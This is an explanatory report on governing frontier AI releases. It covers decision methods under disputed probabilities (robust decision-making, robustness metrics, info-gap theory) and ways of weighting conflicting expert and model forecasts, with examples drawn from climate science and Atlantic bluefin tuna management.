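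OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct only if it rigorously confirms the facts, publicly discloses the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the less protective one would not be allowed to go lower. But a third company that ignored the rule could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

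Total risk can also rise without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a nationwide hospital shutdown was 0.5% before AI, and a body lets each new model raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points above its level with existing models. If ten models each add the maximum, the chance reaches 1.5%, even though every model passed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models. European transport regulators also use a comparative test, but theirs doesn't permit a small increase each time, because it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

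A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so that developer adds 3.2 percentage points. If each developer's chance is 1%, the total is about 3% and each adds about a third of it, as the post claims. The commenter's arithmetic is right but hardly reassuring, because a developer's marginal risk shrinks as the other developers become more dangerous.

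A body could limit the creep by measuring every release against the same baseline year, such as 2023. In the shutdown example, if it allowed AI to add a total of 0.3 points, the fourth model would fail. Its developer could fairly object that the model was no worse than the first three, and companies would have a reason to release early, before the allowance ran out. To avoid these problems, the body would need the power to make earlier developers tighten their safeguards too.

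## Comparing deployment options without agreed probabilities

A threshold can rule out some options, but several may pass, and the members still have to choose one. The break-even rule compares one safeguard with one disaster. Choosing between four kinds of release is harder, because each does better in some futures than in others and the members may never agree on how likely those futures are.

### One table, three different choices

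Suppose the body considers three futures. The model's safeguards hold in the first, partly fail in the second and fail badly in the third. The table below gives invented figures for the net value of each option, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the harm to everyone affected.

| Option | Safeguards hold | Partly fail | Fail badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 10 | −2 | −40 |
| Staged release | 7 | 3 | −8 |
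| Vetted users only | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members accept every figure in the table but disagree about the odds. The developer gives the three futures probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The regulator says 70%, 20% and 10%, and the affected groups say 40%, 30% and 30%. On the regulator's odds, the expected value of staged release is 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.7. The same sum for every option and party gives these results:

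| Option | Developer's odds | Regulator's odds | Affected groups' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | **8.42** | 2.6 | −8.6 |
| Staged release | 6.49 | **4.7** | 1.3 |
| Vetted users only | 2.87 | 2.4 | **1.5** |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each party prefers a different option. They could pool their probabilities, but they would first have to agree on how much each party's estimate should count. They can instead work out which probabilities would make each option the best.

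Fix the chance of partial failure at 10% for now, and let *q* be the chance of bad failure. The chance that the safeguards hold is then 0.9 − *q*, and the expected values are:

- broad release: 10(0.9 − *q*) − 0.2 − 40*q* = 8.8 − 50*q*
- staged release: 7(0.9 − *q*) + 0.3 − 8*q* = 6.6 − 15*q*
- vetted users only: 3(0.9 − *q*) + 0.2 − *q* = 2.9 − 4*q*

Broad and staged release are equally good when 2.2 = 35*q*, so *q* is about 6%. Staged and vetted release are equally good when 3.7 = 11*q*, so *q* is about 34%. Staged release is best between those values. Holding the model back is best only if *q* exceeds 72.5%.

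As with the break-even rule, the members only need to agree on which range *q* falls in. The regulator's 10% and the affected groups' 30% are both in the range for staged release. The affected groups chose vetted release because they also put the chance of partial failure at 30%, which lowers the upper limit from 34% to about 28%, but they expect staged release to be worth only $0.2 billion less than vetted release. The developer's 1% is the outlier, so the main remaining question is whether the chance of bad failure is above or below about 6%, and the body can direct its testing budget there.

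### Robust decision-making, step by step

Robust decision-making applies this backwards reasoning to problems with too many futures for a small table. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s over computer simulations of war. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the conflict. The colleagues declined, saying the models existed to provide insight. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) later described how analysts can still use such models, by running them many times under different assumptions to learn what follows from each, without claiming that any of the assumptions is true. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method's purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions.

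Analysts first frame the problem by listing the uncertainties outside the body's control, the options, the relationships that connect the two to results, and the measures of success. The hospital case already has a simple relationship, the break-in formula *N* × *b* × *s*, where *N* is the number of yearly attempts, *b* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and *s* is the share of networks they break into. An option fails if it leads to more than one extra break-in a year.

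Next, the analysts test every option in many futures. Suppose the members can't agree on the inputs, so the analysts include everyone's figures: 20, 50, 100 or 200 attempts; 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of attackers getting past the safeguards; and 10%, 30% or 50% of networks broken into. These combine into 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 futures. Assume that staged release halves the number of attempts and that vetting cuts it to a tenth. Broad release then fails in 13 of the 48 futures, staged release in 6 and vetted release in none. This doesn't mean staged release has a 12.5% chance of failure, because the members have no reason to think the 48 futures are equally likely.

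The third step is *scenario discovery*, a search for the conditions in which an option fails. Analysts look for a "box", a set of ranges for a few uncertainties, that contains most of the failures and little else. Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, developed it as a process that analysts and stakeholders carry out together. Two numbers describe how good a box is:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the failures that fall inside the box.
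- **Density** is the share of the futures inside the box that are failures.

Two boxes for staged release show how one can rise at the expense of the other.

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 attempts, at least 4% past the safeguards, at least 30% of networks | 8 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| 200 attempts, at least 4% past the safeguards, at least 30% of networks | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

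A cautious body would probably use the first box as its warning, since it misses nothing. Both boxes are also easy to explain to a hospital board, whereas a description with ten conditions may be accurate but too complicated to be useful in a meeting.

With thousands of futures, analysts need an algorithm to find the box. A common one, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice at the edge of one variable's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density of what remains. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software from Delft University of Technology, works through a set of 882 runs with 89 cases of interest. The first box has a density of 100% and a coverage of 51%, so it contains 45 of the 89 cases and no other runs. However, it restricts six variables and does not explain the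 other 44 cases. Analysts can repeat the search on fresh runs to check that a box is not an accident of one sample.

In the fourth step, the members look at the trade-offs. Vetted release passes in all 48 futures, but in the payoff table it gives up $4 billion compared with staged release if the safeguards hold. Analysts can also show which option has the highest expected value for each combination of probabilities. The parties' estimates run from 9% to 30% for partial failure and from 1% to 30% for bad failure. Within these ranges, staged release is best for 88% of combinations, broad release for 11% and vetted release for 1%. Across all possible combinations, vetted release would lead with 47%, against 41% for staged release. The first comparison is more useful here because it leaves out probabilities that no member believes.

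The final step is to improve the options, using the boxes to decide where to begin. If the developer could keep *b* at or below 2%, staged release would pass in all 48 futures. The body could also add a brake that requires the developer to stop admitting users once attempts reach 100 a year. Suppose the brake changes the payoffs of staged release from 7, 3 and −8 to 6, 3 and −3. The affected groups now expect 2.4 from it and prefer it to vetted release. The regulator expects 4.5, only 0.2 less than without the brake. The developer still prefers broad release, but the other two parties now have an option they can both accept, without anyone changing their probabilities. The analysts then test the new option in the same way, since it may fail under conditions that did not matter before.

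### A full-scale example, and a search for better options

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology*, used an early version of the method to ask whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Their simulation had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly new technologies would become cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. They required every simulated future to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years. A search algorithm then looked for the most varied set of futures that met this test and found 1,611. Projected mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

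Robalino and Lempert compared four policies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. The tax alone did best where new technologies spread easily and climate damage was low. The combination did best elsewhere, and it was not much worse where the tax alone was better. Economists who disagreed about whether to trust markets could therefore see how much their expectations had to differ before they should support different policies. The conclusion rested on a handful of the 30 inputs, so Robalino and Lempert ran a computer search of the others for futures that would overturn it and found none. Such a search helps guard against wishful thinking, but it can't find a danger that the simulation leaves out.

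*Many Objective Robust Decision Making* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, 2013) added a way to generate options. The paper demonstrated it on a Texan city that could secure its water through permanent rights, short-term leases and options to buy later. An evolutionary algorithm creates random plans, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. As with a consequence table, it drops a plan only if another beats it on some objective and loses on none. Analysts then test the surviving plans in many futures and use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which each one fails.

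For a frontier release, the algorithm could vary the number of first users, the length of each stage, the share of conversations the developer monitors and the strictness of identity checks. Days of hospital closure and the developer's revenue would remain separate objectives, so the members would not need to weight the criteria before seeing what was possible. They might also discover a plan nobody had proposed.

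The search can miss safer plans and require a lot of computing. Analysts have usually searched in a best-estimate future first, then tested the results in other futures. This may discard a plan that is slightly worse in the expected future but much safer in others. Searching in several bad futures as well reduces this risk but takes more computing. Four features with ten settings each give 10,000 plans, and testing each in 1,000 futures takes 10 million runs. These runs are quick with the break-in formula, but a simulation that needed one minute per run would occupy a single computer for 19 years.

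### Why measures of robustness disagree

"Does acceptably well across many futures" can mean several things, and each leads to a different calculation. The *regret* of an option in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result available there. If the safeguards hold, for instance, vetted release yields 3 and broad release yields 10, so the regret of vetted release is 7. Applied to the payoff table, the common measures of robustness give different answers:

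| Measure | What the body compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (maximax) | Each option's highest value | Broad release (10) |
| Worst case (maximin) | Each option's lowest value | Hold back (0) |
| Smallest maximum regret | Each option's largest regret: 40 for broad, 8 for staged, 7 for vetted, 10 for holding back | Vetted users only (7) |
| Equal weights | The average over the three futures | Vetted users only (1.33) |
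| Good enough | The number of futures with a value of at least 3 | Staged release (2 of 3) |

Every option ranks first under at least one measure, even though the figures stay the same. Hurwicz's rule, which scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, makes the reason easier to see. If the best case gets less than 25% of the weight, the body holds the model back. It chooses vetted release between 25% and 64%, staged release between 64% and 91%, and broad release above 91%. The weight reflects how cautious the members are, which testing the model cannot determine.

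*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains such disagreements by dividing each measure into three choices. Analysts first decide what to record for each future: the result itself, the regret, or only whether the result was good enough. They then select which futures to count, such as the worst one or all of them. Finally, they decide how to combine the selected figures, for example by averaging. Two measures tend to rank options alike if they are built from similar choices, and all measures rank one option above another if it does better in every future.

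McPhail and colleagues tested this with 11 measures on three water problems: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply across 125 futures, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy across 28 futures, and 11 flood-protection plans for an imaginary Dutch river across 3,000 futures. They calculated how often two measures ranked a pair of options the same way, which would be about 50% of the time if the rankings were random.

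| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Worst case and maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Best case and maximum regret | 92% | 50% | 78% | 96% | 71% |
| Worst case and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

The choice of measure hardly affected the ranking by damage on the Dutch river, but it mattered a great deal in Adelaide. There, maximum regret, which is reputed to be a cautious measure, agreed with the best-case measure on 92% of pairs and with the worst-case measure on only 46%. The pattern was almost exactly reversed for flooding at Lake Como. A body therefore can't assume that a measure will be cautious just because it was cautious on another problem.

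In other comparisons, too, measures of robustness sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) tested two measures based on regret and two based on being good enough. By McPhail and colleagues' account, the choice of measure could change which plan ranked first, though the two regret measures tended to agree. *How robust is a robust policy?* applied five measures to a European energy policy and found that each emphasised a different aspect of robustness. It recommends using several, and found the most useful were those that report average performance separately from the spread around it. By contrast, *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) found that three approaches to robustness led to similar strategies for limiting pollution in a lake that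 might suddenly deteriorate, which suggests that disagreement isn't inevitable.

McPhail and colleagues suggest using a good-enough measure when a result must meet a fixed requirement, such as a city not running out of water, and regret when a body worries about paying for protection it turns out not to need. They also suggest giving bad futures more weight when the consequences of failure are more severe. In the hospital case, the body might apply a good-enough measure to days of closure and regret to diagnoses missed while a model is held back. The members would still have to decide how much a missed diagnosis matters compared with a day of closure.

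### Info-gap theory and its critics

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before an option stops being acceptable. If *r* is the lowest acceptable result, an option's *horizon* is the largest distance *h* such that the option yields at least *r* for every value of the unknown within *h* of the estimate. The option with the largest horizon is the most robust.

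This example uses the payoff table with partial failure fixed at 10%, a best estimate of 5% for bad failure, and a required expected value of $2 billion. Broad release meets the requirement until bad failure reaches 13.6%, vetted release until 22.5% and staged release until 30.7%. Subtracting the 5% estimate gives horizons of 8.6, 17.5 and 25.7 percentage points, so staged release is the most robust. If the members required only $1 billion, vetted release would be more robust than staged release, with a horizon of 42.5 points against 32.3. The method shows how much tolerance for error each option loses as the required value *r* increases.

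The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method only examines values near the estimate, which may be irrelevant if uncertainty is severe and the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the body's best estimate is 50 attacks a year. Option A copes with only up to 90 attacks. Option B copes with any number up to 1,000 except between 70 and 80, where its monitoring staff are overloaded and a second team has not yet started work. The horizon is 40 for A and 20 for B, so A ranks higher, although B succeeds across far more of the range. If the true number turned out to be 500, the body would have chosen the option that fails.

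Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is an old idea under a new name. In *A Bird's View of Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2010), he presents it as a simple "stability radius" model, which engineers use to study small disturbances, and he has shown that it can be written as a worst-case calculation. Ben-Haim denies that it is a worst-case method, because a true worst-case analysis requires a known limit on how bad things could get, and under severe uncertainty there may not be one. Info-gap theory doesn't require that limit, because the members state a result they could accept and then find out how much error in the estimate it allows. Defenders add that the estimate is still the best anyone has, so it is useful to know how far it can be trusted.

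Both sides are partly right about the mathematics, because the calculation looks for the worst result only within the horizon, but the horizon is an output, not an assumption. Sniedovich's objection to the starting point seems more serious for a deployment body, whose members dispute the estimate. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their comparison for this reason, and also because it assumes that all the uncertain factors move away from their estimates at the same rate. A body could reduce the problem by repeating the calculation from each party's estimate. With partial failure at 10% and a requirement of $2 billion, staged release has the largest horizon whether the starting point is 1%, 10% or 30%. If different starting points had favored different options, the method would not have settled the dispute.

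### How the set-up can favour a party

Since every option in the payoff table wins under some measure, a party that chooses the measure after seeing the table can choose which option wins. A developer could argue for a rule that gives heavy weight to the best case, and an opponent of any release could insist on judging each option by its worst case. Both rules are well established, so each party could defend its choice honestly.

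A loss limit offers the same opportunity. Suppose the body excludes any option that could lose more than a set amount, then uses the regulator's probabilities to choose among the rest. Staged release could lose up to $8 billion, so the body would select it under a $10 billion limit but would select vetted release under a $5 billion limit. Both limits are round numbers that sound prudent, and a member who had seen the table would know that the choice between them determined the decision. Adding the brake would largely settle this dispute, since the revised option could lose at most $3 billion, which is within both limits.

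The choice of futures can be just as important, though it looks more technical. If the developer persuades the others that bad failure is too far-fetched to include, the worst-case measure points to staged release instead of holding back, and maximum regret points to staged release instead of vetted release. Splitting a future can also change the result. If the developer divides "safeguards hold" into one future in which a rival launches a similar model and one in which no rival does, with the same payoffs in both, staged release now beats vetted release by 2.25 to 1.75 under equal weights. Hospitals could respond by dividing "fail badly" into attacks on hospitals and attacks on their suppliers. If they made that split in the original table, staged release would be good enough in two of four futures, which is no longer a majority.

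The range chosen for a single input has a similar effect. In the break-in example, staged release fails in 6 of the 48 futures, or 12.5%. If the developer removes the futures with 200 attempts a year, it fails in 2 of 36, or about 6%. If the hospitals add futures with 400 attempts, it fails in 13 of 60, or about 22%. Any of these figures could appear in a press release as the result of testing the plan in dozens of futures.

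A party can also manipulate a comparison based on regret by adding an option, because regret depends on which options are in the table. Suppose a developer proposes publishing the model's files for anyone to download, with payoffs of 12, −20 and −100. None of the three parties would choose this option given its own probabilities. But if the safeguards hold, the best available payoff is now 12 instead of 10, which raises the maximum regret of vetted release from 7 to 9. The maximum regret of staged release stays at 8, so staged release replaces vetted release as the option with the lowest maximum regret.

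Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object more generally that any sensible decision rule gives the same answer as expected utility with some set of probabilities, so avoiding probabilities only hides them. The split futures support their point, since counting a future twice under equal weights doubles its probability relative to the others. The objection applies less to the break-even calculation, which shows what each member would have to believe to support each option. A body should therefore treat the ranges of probabilities as its main result and a robustness score as a supplement.

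The members can also make these moves harder by fixing the measure, the loss limit and the rules for adding futures before anyone fills in the payoffs. Every party should be able to add a future, as long as the report shows the results with and without it. If several measures rank the same option first, the choice of measure matters less, and if they conflict, the members know which value judgement they still have to discuss.

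### What anyone has tried on AI

No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have published a full robust decision-making analysis of a frontier AI release. Proposals to use the method in AI governance generally date back to at least 2022. Some advocates want to build agent-based models, simulations in which each company, government or group of users follows its own rules and reacts to the others. A search algorithm would then look for policies that perform reasonably well across tens of thousands of futures. The proposals include outlines for two problems, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk, but their author describes these outlines as very rough and reports no results.

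A more recent proposal, from 2026, calls for free software that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans, or a consultancy that would do this for them. Its author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance. The examples concern political shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, rather than the release of a particular AI model. The author warns that if many organisations relied on the same software, they would share its blind spots, and that AI companies could study a public version to predict what safety groups would do and lobby officials first. Mistakes in the code could also lead to bad advice, though the author expects policy experts to notice the worst of it.

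Modeling Transformative AI Risk is a project to map the arguments about dangers from advanced AI. Its long-term plan is to turn the map into a model that calculates probabilities from experts' judgements. Users could replace those judgements with their own, so a deployment body might use such a model to explore its members' disagreements. But a calculated probability alone would not settle whose judgement to trust.

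The main obstacle is the lack of a good simulation. Water planners have long records of rainfall and river flow, and they broadly agree on how a reservoir fills. Robalino and Lempert could require their futures to match 50 years of economic history. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, their safeguards change with each release, and there is no accepted model of how criminals choose their tools. A simulation that covered all this could contain so many guesses that its precision would mislead the people using it. It could also be too complicated for a hospital representative to question, which would give more influence to the party that built it.

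A body could start with a much smaller analysis. The payoff table fits on one page, and a spreadsheet can run the 48 futures of the break-in formula in less than a second. Experts and affected groups could supply the ranges in an afternoon, and every member could check the arithmetic. The body could try this on a model that has been on sale for a year, using only what people knew before its release. It could then compare the ranges with the attacks that investigators recorded to see whether any of the 48 futures covered what happened.

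## Weighting projections and forecasts that conflict

In the payoff table for the four kinds of release, the developer put the chance that the safeguards fail badly at 1%, the regulator at 10% and the affected groups at 30%. A body that wants a single figure has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. Arguing over the weights could take months and cause bad feeling, since it amounts to ranking the members' judgement. The body should therefore first check whether the weights would change its choice.

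If the body takes a weighted average of the three sets of probabilities, the expected value of each option is the same weighted average of the values the parties calculated separately. Staged release beats broad release by $2.1 billion on the regulator's probabilities and by $9.9 billion on the affected groups', but loses by $1.93 billion on the developer's. If the affected groups get no weight, broad release wins only if the developer gets more than 2.1/(2.1 + 1.93), or about 52%. If the other two parties share the remaining weight equally, the developer needs about 76%. Vetted release wins only if the affected groups get more than 92%. Hardly anyone would propose such weights, so the members can choose staged release without agreeing on exact weights.

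### The case for equal weights

When the weights do matter, the obvious starting point is to weight all forecasters equally, which avoids arguments about who is better. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to improve on simple averages by giving more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors, but the simple average often does better. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. One explanation is that a short record gives a poor estimate of the right weights, and the errors in the weights reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it.

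The members still have to agree on whether to give equal weight to each expert or to each party. If the developer sends four experts who all say 1%, and the regulator and the affected groups send one each, weighting experts equally lowers the average chance of bad failure from 13.7% to 7.3%. Weighting parties equally avoids this, but it gives a party with four independent experts no credit for the extra evidence.

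The result also depends on what the body averages. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a survey in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the experts' best guesses averaged 533. Analysts got close to 200 when they instead combined the experts' full probability distributions and took the middle of the combined distribution.

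Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is worse than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one expert expects 0 to 1 hospital break-ins next year and another expects 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes. Averaging the probabilities keeps both ranges in the combined forecast and shows that the experts disagree.

### Accuracy and independence in climate science

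Climate scientists face this problem with computer models instead of people. Dozens of institutions run climate models and get different amounts of warming. For years the usual practice was to give every model equal weight. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) argue that this practice rests on assumptions that don't hold, because many models share ideas or large parts of their code, and some reproduce the present climate much worse than others. All the models may also leave out the same process, in which case actual warming could fall outside the range they project.

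Their alternative gives model *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*D*ᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−*S*ᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. *D*ᵢ is the distance between the model's results and observations, so the top of the fraction shrinks as a model gets less accurate. *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*. If a model resembles no other, the bottom is about 1 and has no effect. If two models are identical, it is 2 for each of them, and together they count as one. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how harshly the formula treats inaccuracy and how close two models must be before they count as near-copies.

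Suppose models A and B are copies of each other, with *D* equal to σ_D, while C is unlike either and has half their error. A and B each get a weight of e⁻¹/2, or 0.18, and C gets e^(−0.25), or 0.78. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 16% each for A and B and 68% for C. Equal weighting would have given the two copies two-thirds of the total weight and C one-third.

Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to Arctic sea ice. Some models simulated almost no September ice today, and others simulated more in 2100 than satellites measure now. The full set was inconclusive about the end of the century under a medium-emissions pathway. The weighted set suggested nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice.

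Nobody could check the weighting against the year 2100, so the researchers treated each model in turn as the truth, weighted the others by how well they matched its past, and looked at whether the weighted range contained its future. The range did so about 90% of the time, as it should, only when σ_D was at least 0.37. Below that value, the weighting was overconfident because it relied on too few models. When the researchers kept only one model per institution, the minimum rose to 0.57 and the projected ranges became about 20% wider.

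Several of the newest generation of climate models project faster warming than other evidence supports, so the UN climate panel adjusted its own projections. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) later warned, in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, that researchers who simply average all the models will overstate future warming. They suggested leaving out models whose warming rate falls outside the range the panel considers likely, or describing effects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, without saying when it will arrive. A deployment body could apply the second approach by agreeing what it will do once AI models reach a certain ability, whatever the date.

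Critics of weighting argue that a good match with the past doesn't prove a model will predict the future, that relying on a few models is risky, and that excluding a country's model from an international assessment is politically awkward. Knutti and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They want researchers to judge models by their fitness for a particular question, publish unweighted results alongside weighted ones, and return to equal weights when nobody knows which observations matter.

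For AI, the formula's denominator is easier to use than its numerator, because there are few relevant observations from which to calculate *D*. But members can ask whether two forecasters use the same data, model or employer's figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, share a forecasting model, so a body should not count their dates as two independent estimates.

### Testing the experts first

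In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts' judgments by how well they answer calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the true answers or will soon learn them. Experts answer them along with the questions that the decision depends on. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

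The analysts then calculate two scores. The first, *statistical accuracy*, measures how well the true answers match the expert's probabilities. About 5% should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the high value. If *s*ᵢ is the actual share of answers in interval *i* and *p*ᵢ is the expected share, the mismatch is *I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). For *n* questions, analysts compare 2*nI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

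On ten questions, an expert with 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four intervals gets an accuracy score of 0.68. An overconfident expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3, whose ranges missed the truth six times, scores about 0.002. The other score, *informativeness*, rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and analysts can set it to zero if accuracy falls below a cut-off. Halving the width of every range roughly doubles informativeness, which is far too little to offset the second expert's low accuracy score.

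Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. The analysts calculated performance weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also improved best guesses, as simply averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination.

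They also checked whether good scores were due to luck. In each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts a thousand times, creating panels in which nobody had any lasting skill. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. But they estimate that in about a fifth of panels the experts don't differ in any lasting way, and the extra work gains nothing for those panels.

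Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights still work on new questions and whether they reward honest answers to each question. An expert who knew every answer, for example, would score best by deliberately missing one in ten, because the score penalizes too few misses. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen raised. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, a 2017 review that Cooke co-wrote, found that performance weights won in all but one of 33 studies when tested on the same questions used to set them, but acknowledged that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Cooke has contributed to much of the supporting research.

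The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. When the weights were calculated from only 13 of the questions, eight experts received some weight for at least one selection. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to all of the total, depending on which 13 questions were used. The evidence supports the method in general but gives less reason to trust any one set of weights.

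No deployment body appears to have used Cooke's weights for a frontier release. Suitable questions exist, such as how many hospitals reported an intrusion last quarter, or how many of the 20 copied networks an older model broke into in unpublished tests. The developer's engineers would probably do best on questions about tests and hospital security staff on questions about hospitals, so each side would have a reason to ask for more of its own kind. The body could require equal numbers of both, and also report the result with all experts weighted equally.

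### Atlantic bluefin tuna and the 48 oceans

Fisheries managers have a way to make the weights matter less. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for bluefin, which governments dispute because the fish is so valuable. ICCAT describes an eastern and a western stock that travel long distances and mix, so a boat in the western Atlantic may catch eastern fish.

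Scientists could not agree on how many western bluefin tuna the ocean can support, and decades of catch records fit two possibilities. If conditions worsened in the 1970s, the stock may already be close to its new natural size, but if they didn't, the stock is badly depleted and boats should catch less until it recovers.

The commission eventually stopped trying to decide which explanation was right and used *management strategy evaluation*. Analysts build several *operating models*, each a simulated ocean based on different assumptions, and propose *management procedures*, fixed rules that turn survey data into a catch limit. They test every rule in every ocean and compare the results. In each test, the computer generates imperfect data from the simulated ocean, the rule sets a catch limit, the simulated fish respond, and the cycle repeats for simulated decades. The method closely resembles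 robust decision-making, except that the options are rules that react to new data.

According to ICCAT (2022), the bluefin analysts built 48 operating models by combining three scenarios for the arrival of young fish, two for spawning and natural deaths, four for the size of the two populations, and two levels of trust in data on fish length. In one scenario, the western stock became less productive in the mid-1970s and the eastern stock more productive in the mid-1980s. In another, neither stock's productivity changed.

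The scientists rated how plausible each assumption was, and these ratings set the weight of each simulated ocean. If they had given one scenario for young fish 50%, one spawning assumption 60%, one population size 30% and one view of the length data 80%, the ocean combining all four would get 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2% of the weight, compared with 1/48, or 2.1%, under equal weights. Unlike Cooke's weights, these ratings aren't tested against known answers. Many of ICCAT's scientists also come from countries with bluefin fleets, which is a good reason to collect the ratings before anyone sees how they affect the choice of rule.

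Scientists, managers and stakeholders discussed the results using four kinds of indicator: stock health, the risk of collapse, catch size and how much the catch limit changes between periods. Crews and processors care about the last one because they have loans to repay. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022) listed eight candidate rules from six international teams as of May 2022, and four remained by the autumn.

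The governments' choices shaped the rules directly. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), in *BR CMP as at end August 2022*, tuned theirs to requirements the managers had set in July. They also added an adjustment that cut the variation in catch limits by about 25% with hardly any loss on the other indicators. A consequence table would have shown the members how little this improvement worsened the other indicators.

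ICCAT adopted the Butterworth and Rademeyer rule in November 2022. The rule had to give each stock at least a 60% chance of being healthy, and no more than a 15% chance of falling below a danger level in the later years of the simulation. The first limits, for 2023 to 2025, were 40,570 tonnes a year in the east and 2,726 in the west. The commission applied the rule again in 2025 and raised the eastern limit by about a fifth for the next three years. It also adopted a procedure for North Atlantic swordfish in 2024. This suggests that governments will follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, though it is too early to know whether the western stock will do as well as it did in the simulations.

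A deployment body could test a rule for staged release in the same way. The rule might let the developer double the number of users each month unless recorded attempts to misuse the model rise above a trigger. Analysts could test the rule in the 48 futures of the break-in formula and adjust it until it did acceptably well in nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have done this for a frontier model. The tuna scientists had decades of catch data and well-understood biology to build on. ICCAT's *BFT Management Strategy Evaluation (MSE)* (2022) dates the first papers to 2011, so their rule took 11 years. A frontier model may be out of date in one year, so the body would have to develop a rule for releases in general and reuse it.

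### How fast AI is improving

Forecasts of AI progress often start from METR's time horizons for software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives different doubling times depending on the trend's start date.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 9 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 13 months |
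| 2019 | roughly 200 days | 3.5-fold | 20 months |

These three come from one line of data, and the models released since 2024 count towards all of them, so it would be a mistake to average them as if they were separate opinions. The disagreement is over a factual question, whether progress permanently sped up around 2024. Knutti and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sea ice, where part of the recent decline may be natural variation, so extending the latest trend could overstate the loss.

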